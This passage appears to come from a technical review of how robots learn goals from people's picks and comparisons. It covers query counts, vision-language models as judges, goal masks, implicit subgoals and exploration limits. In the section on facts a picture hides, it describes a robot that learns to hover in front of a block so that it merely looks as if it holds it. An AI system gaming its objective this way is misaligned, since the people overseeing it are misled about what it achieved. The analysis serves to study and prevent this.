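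The 2026 version matched PEBBLE with half as many answers on most of its eight simulated tasks, and with 80% fewer on opening a drawer. When the small model had already learned to judge a related task, 2,500 answers worked as well as 25,000. The 2025 version needed half as many answers on a new task and a quarter as many on a related one. Because these totals are so large and each task was run five times, a program probably gave the answers rather than a person, so the savings with real users could differ.

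Some answers still have to come from the user. In the 2025 study, the robot made little progress when the small model's labels went through the filter without any human answers. The reward network had learned from the same wrong labels, so checking the labels against it made the errors worse.

A large percentage saving can still leave the user with many queries to answer. Even 2,500 answers is 250 times the number of picks in the valve experiment, although the tasks differ and the hybrids fit a whole reward function.

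### What is left for the user

The user still has to state the task and word it with some care. For the cube task, Wang and colleagues asked the model to judge the distance between the cube and the hole, instead of writing "sweep the cube into the hole." That wording lets the model compare two attempts even when both fail. Someone may also have to find a camera position from which the model can see progress.

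A model can only partly replace the user in checking the outcome. *VISOR* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a robot had done its task. GPT rarely mistook a failure for a success, and when it judged that an object was inside its container, it was right 98% of the time. But it rejected many real successes, and Gemini recognised significantly more of them. A user who relied on GPT could mainly check the attempts it rejected. A model's mistakes may matter less during training. In *VaDar* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash judged whether a simulated kitchen robot had completed each intermediate step. The robot learned more slowly at first than with perfect judgements but reached a similar final success rate.

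Models are also less reliable at judging how a task should be done. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), the best model chose a suitable path for a robot 74.4% of the time when the instruction concerned distance from objects, but 63.9% when it concerned the style of the path.

No model can reliably infer a preference that the user never expressed, such as wanting the valve's handle to line up with a mark on the wall, but the user can convey it immediately by picking from a slate. In DDLfP, a model could make the early picks, when the options differ a lot and any progress is good, and the user could make the last few. The accuracy figures suggest this could work, but the hybrid experiments tested comparisons of clips rather than picks of goal states.

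## When does a picked state misstate what the user wants?

A user can answer every query honestly and still give the robot the wrong goal. The user judges a still image of how an episode ended, and the robot then trains to reproduce that entire state as fast as it can, by any route it finds. But the user may care about only some details of the state, may not want the robot to move as fast as possible, and may object to some routes.

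### When the manner matters

Some tasks have no final state. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that running doesn't fit their method directly, so they treat it as a task with a very distant goal, the farthest state the robot can reach before the episode ends. This works because running fast and getting far are nearly the same. It would not work for walking at a steady pace or jogging on the spot.

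DDLfP also rewards speed whether or not the user wants it. Suppose two policies turn the valve to the same position, one in 20 steps and the other gently in 150. The distances add up to 210 for the fast policy and 11,325 for the gentle one, so training strongly favours the fast policy. The user would see two identical pictures in the slate and could not object. One remedy would be to make forceful movements add more to the distance, but somebody would have to write or teach that rule.

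The main alternative is to compare clips, which show the movement itself. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, used such comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged robot several ways of running backwards. When their program looked for different skills in the raw joint positions and speeds, the robot learned nothing relevant. They then fitted a reward network to the comparisons and described each state by the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The robot then learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when they explicitly told the program to vary speed.

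In that experiment, a program answered using a score for backward movement, so the network had an unusually clear signal. The running experiments showed that clips also tend to require more answers than picks. For a valve that has to turn gently, a user could pick the final angle and compare a few clips to teach the penalty for a step, but none of these methods combines the two.

### Details that become part of the goal

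When the user picks a picture of the valve at 180 degrees, the position of the fingers also becomes part of the goal. The state consists of 19 numbers: nine joint angles, nine joint speeds and the valve's angle. Suppose a program measures closeness to the goal by the average squared difference between these numbers. In state A, the valve is exactly right, but each finger joint is 0.3 radians away from the picked state. In state B, the fingers match, but the valve is 0.5 radians (29 degrees) short. The program rates B as closer to the goal, even though only A has the valve at 180 degrees.

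| Numbers compared | State A (valve right) | State B (valve 29° short) |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Valve angle only | 0 | 0.25 |

With all 19 numbers, the unfinished state is closer to the goal than the finished one.

Dynamical distance probably makes incidental details in the picked state less of a problem, because it measures the time needed to restore each one. Fingers can return to a pose in a few steps, while turning the valve takes longer. But a detail that the robot can't restore could still be a serious problem. If a loose screw lay beside the valve in the picked image, the hand might turn the valve correctly and still never reach the goal.

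Vélez García and colleagues address this with goal-set relabelling. Like ordinary hindsight relabelling, it treats a recorded state as the goal after the fact. The program then draws a mask q, which has a 1 for each state variable that counts and a 0 for each that doesn't. A state s reaches the goal g if

(1/n) · Σ qᵢ · (sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of ones in the mask and ε is a tolerance. One recorded state can therefore serve as an example of many goals, such as "the cube is here" or "the gripper is here".

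The network takes the mask as an input, and learned placeholders replace the values that don't count. During training, the program draws masks that cover the full state, randomly chosen variables or blocks of neighbouring variables, so nobody has to label the variables. After training, a user can change what counts as success without retraining the network.

This method more than doubled the average success rate on manipulation tasks, but its effect varied widely. With an algorithm that learns distances, success on one two-cube task rose from 0% to 49%. But for a four-legged robot in a maze, success fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another.

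Vélez García and colleagues also gave a single trained network several kinds of goal in a one-cube task:

| What has to match | Full-state goals | Masked goals |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a raised cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

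The mask made the combination of cube position and rotation harder to reach. The researchers suggest that the recordings may contain too few useful examples, or that learning about one variable may interfere with learning about another.

In DDLfP, a mask might take only one more click: after picking a picture, the user would mark the valve. But all these tests used lists of simulated state variables, and a camera image has no entry for the valve. For images, the researchers suggest using object trackers or keypoints. A user could also pick several pictures with the valve at the right angle and the fingers in different poses, so that a program could work out that the fingers don't matter.

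### Steps the user never mentioned

A goal state also doesn't specify the route to it. Suppose a valve has to pass through 90 degrees on its way to 180 to flush a pipe. The user believes the valve turns only clockwise, so they assume every route passes through 90 degrees and see no need to mention it. If the valve also turns anticlockwise, the hand can produce the same final picture without flushing the pipe. The user may have picked a state near 90 degrees earlier in training, but DDLfP replaces each goal with the next one.

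In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues call such a step an implicit subgoal. Their example is a tourist who asks a guide for a route to a museum and expects to pass through the city centre, unaware that the city has a metro. In the tourist's understanding, the centre is a bottleneck, a state that every route to the goal must pass through, but the guide knows a route that avoids it.

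Their method looks for these misunderstandings before the robot acts:

1. The program considers a set of beliefs the user might have about which moves are possible, and finds the bottlenecks under each. To test a state, it penalises visits to that state and checks whether the best plan can still reach the goal without it.
2. It works out which combinations of bottlenecks the robot can visit on the way to the goal.
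3. If the robot can visit all of them, it does so without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, the program asks whether the user wants particular bottlenecks, starting with any that the robot can't visit at all.

The program asks about impossible states first because it can't choose a plan until the user answers. It can ignore any such state the user doesn't want, but if the user does want one, no plan will satisfy them and the program can stop asking.

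In grid worlds with 16 squares, this method took an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. With 64 squares, it took 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments and saved no questions in the fourth. But working out the achievable combinations took more than five minutes for only 64 states, so the method is far from usable on a hand with camera images.

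Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possible step and one that asked a single targeted question. About 69% said they would buy the second. The method assumes that users always answer correctly, but participants chose the response that matched the best plan only 68% of the time. The researchers think this happened because people's beliefs about the tasks differed from the robot's, but it also suggests that real users would answer less reliably than the method requires.

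If the user knows which step matters, a simpler remedy would be to keep an earlier picked state as a required intermediate goal. The hand would then have to reach 90 degrees before it could receive any reward for reaching 180.

### Facts the picture hides

A gripper that stops between the camera and a block can appear to be holding the block. If the user picks an image of this, the robot trains to reproduce it. Hovering in front of a block is easier than grasping it, so more practice only makes the robot better at producing the misleading view. Later queries may not reveal the mistake, because a real grasp would look the same.

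A still picture also hides speed. An upright pole may be balanced, or it may be falling through the vertical.

The best remedy is to show the user evidence that distinguishes a real grasp from an apparent one, such as a second camera angle, a contact sensor reading or a short clip of the gripper lifting. The user can also choose a goal state that is harder to fake. A block in mid-air is better evidence of a grasp than a block on the table with a gripper around it.

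### A dead end that looks close

The state that looks closest to the goal may be the worst place to continue from. In the maze below, the robot starts at S and has to reach G. The dots are corridor squares, and a wall separates D from G.

```
B . C . .
.       .
.       .
S . . D|G
```

| Position | Straight-line distance to G | Steps to G |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 13 |
| S | 4.0 | 10 |
| C | 3.6 | 5 |
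| B | 5.0 | 7 |

A user who picks the state that looks closest to G will soon pick D. After that, only G looks closer, so the user honestly keeps D as the goal in query after query, even though the robot's starting state was better than D.

Random movement can eventually correct this. Suppose the robot reaches its current goal and then takes 20 random steps, moving forwards or backwards along the corridor with equal probability. At D it can only go back, and G is a dock that holds the robot once it arrives. The robot then reaches G in about 0.5% of episodes that explore from D, compared with 26% from C. With ten final states on each slate, a user who has picked D would need about 20 queries on average before seeing a picture of the robot at G.

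HuGE spreads its exploration over many visited states, so it has a better chance of escaping. Suppose the robot has visited every square from D to B, and the goal selector has learned the user's straight-line distances. With α = 1, about 6% of episodes explore from the squares north of S, which lie on the correct route. With α = 3, only one episode in about 8,700 does, because the program relies too heavily on the misleading distances.

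Torne and colleagues illustrate the problem in a maze of nine rooms. A policy trained by relabelling alone walked into the wall between it and the goal. When the robot explored the least visited places, it found the goal, but only after searching both sides of the maze. It got there much faster with guidance about direction.

However, the simulated user was probably too well informed to make the mistake in the small maze. In the four-rooms task, the start and goal rooms are next to each other, with a wall between them. The simulated user's distance from start to goal was about 1.6, while the centres of neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. This suggests it measured the route through all four rooms rather than the straight line through the wall.

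Choosing the state farthest from the start, as DDLUS does, would also work in the small maze. D is only three steps from S, so the program would abandon it once the robot had gone four steps along the other corridor. In a maze with many long branches, the program could waste a lot of time exploring the wrong ones. A user who can see the walls can solve the problem faster by picking B, even though it looks farther away.

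### Mistakes and questions people can't answer

Torne and colleagues tested how HuGE handles random mistakes by adding noise to the distances that the simulated user compared. In one test, the noise had a size of 1. If this is the standard deviation and each distance gets its own noise, the user answers wrongly 36% of the time for two states one room apart, and 13% of the time for two as far apart as the start and the goal. The robot still learned to reach the goal. It needed more practice as the noise increased, but its final policy was no less accurate.

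These results don't carry over directly to DDLfP, where each pick alone sets the goal until the next one. A wrong pick on the robot hand wastes about 17 minutes of movement, plus any time needed to recover a better goal. The last pick matters far more because it set the goal for the final four hours, so asking the last question twice would be worthwhile. If the user is wrong one time in ten and the mistakes are independent, both answers will be the same wrong state at most 1% of the time.

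Users are more likely to make mistakes when the options look alike. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such questions by learning from the ones users skip. Their program represents each clip as a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points apart if the user could choose between the clips, and closer together if not. It also groups preferred clips together and rejected clips together. The program then favours pairs whose distance is typical of questions the user could answer.

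A simulated user could answer 47% to 76% of the questions chosen this way, depending on the task. It could answer 13% to 32% of those chosen by a method that picks pairs on which several reward networks disagree. Disagreement can be a poor guide because the networks may disagree most about clips that people can't tell apart either.

The difference was smaller with real people on a simulated walking task. They could answer 63% of the questions chosen by CLARIFY and 53% of those chosen by disagreement. Their answers matched the true score 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with disagreement, and the learned policies scored 421 and 266, respectively. Each method had only three runs of 100 answers, so these figures are rough.

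When Mu and colleagues asked only the easiest questions, always choosing the pairs most likely to be clear, success at turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%, and success at sweeping an object into a hole fell from 68% to 49%. They suspect that the questions had become too similar.

CLARIFY selects from a large store of recorded clips, while DDLfP shows only the latest ten final states. DDLfP could be changed to show ten clearly different states from all 50 episodes since the last query.

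### Unwanted behaviour between queries

Even a perfect pick doesn't control what the robot does while it practises. On the valve task, the random finger movements at the end of each episode add up to about 33 minutes over the whole run. That much random movement is acceptable for a small robot hand on a valve but would not be for an arm holding a knife.

Hussonnois and colleagues use a kitchen robot with a knife to motivate their method, which uses people's preferences to limit what a robot learns. The program fits a reward to comparisons of the robot's movements and scales it from 0 to 1. States that score at least β form the preferred region, and the program looks for different skills only within that region. During exploration, the robot earns

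r(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(s′ | z)

where r(s) is the preference score, ρ(s) is how often the current skill visits state s, and the last term rewards skill z for covering its own part of the preferred region, represented by states s′.

In a simulated room where the preferred region was one corner, the robot spent more of its practice near that corner than it did with two comparison methods. For the robot that ran backwards, a low β produced skills that covered short distances, while a high β produced faster but more similar skills. The skills varied most in speed at β = 0.5.

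The formula does not guarantee safety, and these experiments didn't measure it. The second term rewards the robot for visiting unfamiliar states. If the preference score stays between 0 and 1, the first two terms can add up to more for a state with the worst score than for a state with the best score, as long as the robot visits the worst state less than 37% as often as the best one. The formula could therefore favor a dangerous state that the robot has rarely visited.

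Preferences also can't prevent a first accident, because people can reject a behaviour only after the robot has performed it. In DDLfP, people might never see the behaviour, since the slate leaves out the middle of every episode. For real hazards, fixed limits on force, speed and joint angles are a better safeguard because they apply from the first episode, whatever the reward.
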